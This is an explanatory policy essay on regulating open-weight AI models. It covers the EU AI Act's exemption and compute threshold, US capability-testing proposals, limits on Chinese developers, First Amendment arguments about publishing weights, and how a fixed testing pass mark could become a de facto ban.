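The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Open-source releases are exempt from some paperwork but still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin imposing fines in August 2026. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, but that doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

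The exemption also depends on the license. In 2025 the Commission advised that a license doesn't qualify if it requires separate agreements with large users. K3's license requires this of larger hosting businesses, and the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* lists a custom license, so both models may fall outside the exemption.

The computing threshold can miss capable open-weight models. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. It estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as many, but calls that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5 scored 150. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it first has to notice that the model may pose one.

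Testing open and closed models alike would base restrictions on capability. Amodei's July proposals included such tests, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also published a plan. Clark writes in *Import AI 465* that it would create a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers under federal supervision. Companies would share their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later by law if the tests worked well. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the plan as part of an emerging industry consensus.

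The US framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but so far doesn't cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web. Anyone worried about irreversible mistakes would want open models reviewed first, because their weights can't be recalled once released.

A US testing law would be easier to enforce against American developers than Chinese ones. The government could forbid American hosting companies to offer an untested model, which would matter for a model as large as K3 because few customers have the hardware to run it themselves. Just Security's proposal to make access to the American market depend on passing tests would work in much the same way. But neither restriction would stop a foreign intelligence service, or a criminal renting servers in another country, from using the model.

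### Limits on Chinese models, and China's own choice

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that advanced Chinese AI poses a serious and growing threat to US national security. It counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. With that many developers, sanctions on one company would achieve little, since users could switch to another developer's model.

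The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company. Adding Moonshot would discourage American businesses from dealing with it, but would leave existing copies of K3 in place. The Commerce Department can also ban foreign software it considers a security risk, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus products in 2024. Some rules are narrower, such as Texas's January 2025 ban on DeepSeek on government devices, which protects the state's own data but doesn't affect what criminals download.

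A rule based on a model's country of origin is also poorly suited to preventing misuse, because it would restrict a weak Chinese model but not a dangerous American one. It makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws or dependence on a rival country, and a government could pursue those aims without restricting open weights in general.

The Chinese government could stop these releases far more effectively than Washington. Its main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't require developers to pass a hacking or biology test before publishing weights, and the government has encouraged open-source AI.

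That policy could change, because Chinese hospitals run vulnerable software too, and the government might decide that its companies' best models are too useful to give to rivals. If it told developers to keep their weights private, the supply of leading open-weight models would shrink quickly, whatever the United States decided. Unless that happens, an American restriction will mostly affect American developers.

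### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

A US law that barred Americans from publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the government once used export controls to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions.

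In one of those cases, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel decided in 1999 that the government couldn't require a license to publish encryption source code. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech.

Weights are a harder case than source code, which a programmer can read to learn how a method works. Nobody learns much by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it online. The government could make a similar argument about a model that builds cyberattacks. Researchers who publish weights for others to study would have a good reply, since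 weights carry information that a written description doesn't.

A narrow rule about models with specific dangerous abilities, with a deadline and a right to appeal, would probably have a better chance in court than a license requirement for every release. Kapoor and Narayanan mention another approach, which is to punish only people who knowingly aid a crime. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed was limited to people who knowingly aided a crime. That limit protects ordinary publishers, but a similar law would do little about open weights, because the developer usually doesn't know who will misuse them.

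A Chinese company publishing models from Beijing has little claim to First Amendment protection, though Americans who want to receive those models may have a stronger claim. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court relied mainly on concerns about users' data. The government could cite that case to defend limits on Chinese models, but downloaded weights can be run without sending any data to China.

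### When a duty to test becomes a ban

If a law only required developers to test a model and publish the results, they would have to spend time and money but could still release the weights. Hassabis's 30-day review would work the same way unless someone had the authority to block a release at the end. If someone did, the pass mark would determine whether the law restricted a few dangerous models or nearly every capable one.

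The law would amount to a ban if it required developers to do things that no open-weight developer can do, such as monitor every user or recall the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Legislators limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control. Without that limit, no developer could have complied after publishing the weights.

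A fair test can have the same effect. Testers should measure what an open-weight model can do with its refusals removed, and the pass mark then limits how capable an openly released model can be. A developer whose model exceeded that limit would have to make the model less capable or keep the weights private.

A fixed ceiling also gets stricter as models improve. Suppose the law had banned open weights for models scoring above 165 on Epoch's hacking index, which was Mythos Preview's score. GLM-5.3 scored 160, so it would have been allowed. But the best closed score rose from 157 in March to 171 by October, or about two points a month. If open-weight models improved at the same rate, they would reach the ceiling within two or three months of GLM-5.3's release. After that, the open-weight models that developers could publish would fall further behind the best closed models.

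Some of this is avoidable. A law could require regulators to meet a deadline for the tests, publish the pass mark in advance and pay small developers' costs. It could also let them raise the ceiling once defenders had had access to closed models of the same ability for six months and the worst flaws had been repaired. For hacking, the restriction would then only delay releases. Regulators would still have to watch for cumulative risk, and slow repairs could hold up a release for longer than planned.

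In biology, the same rule could keep weights private for many years, because defenses take that long to build. Supporters may think such a long ban is justified for a model that could help start a pandemic. They would need foreign governments to enforce it too, since the danger would return as soon as any developer published an equally capable model.
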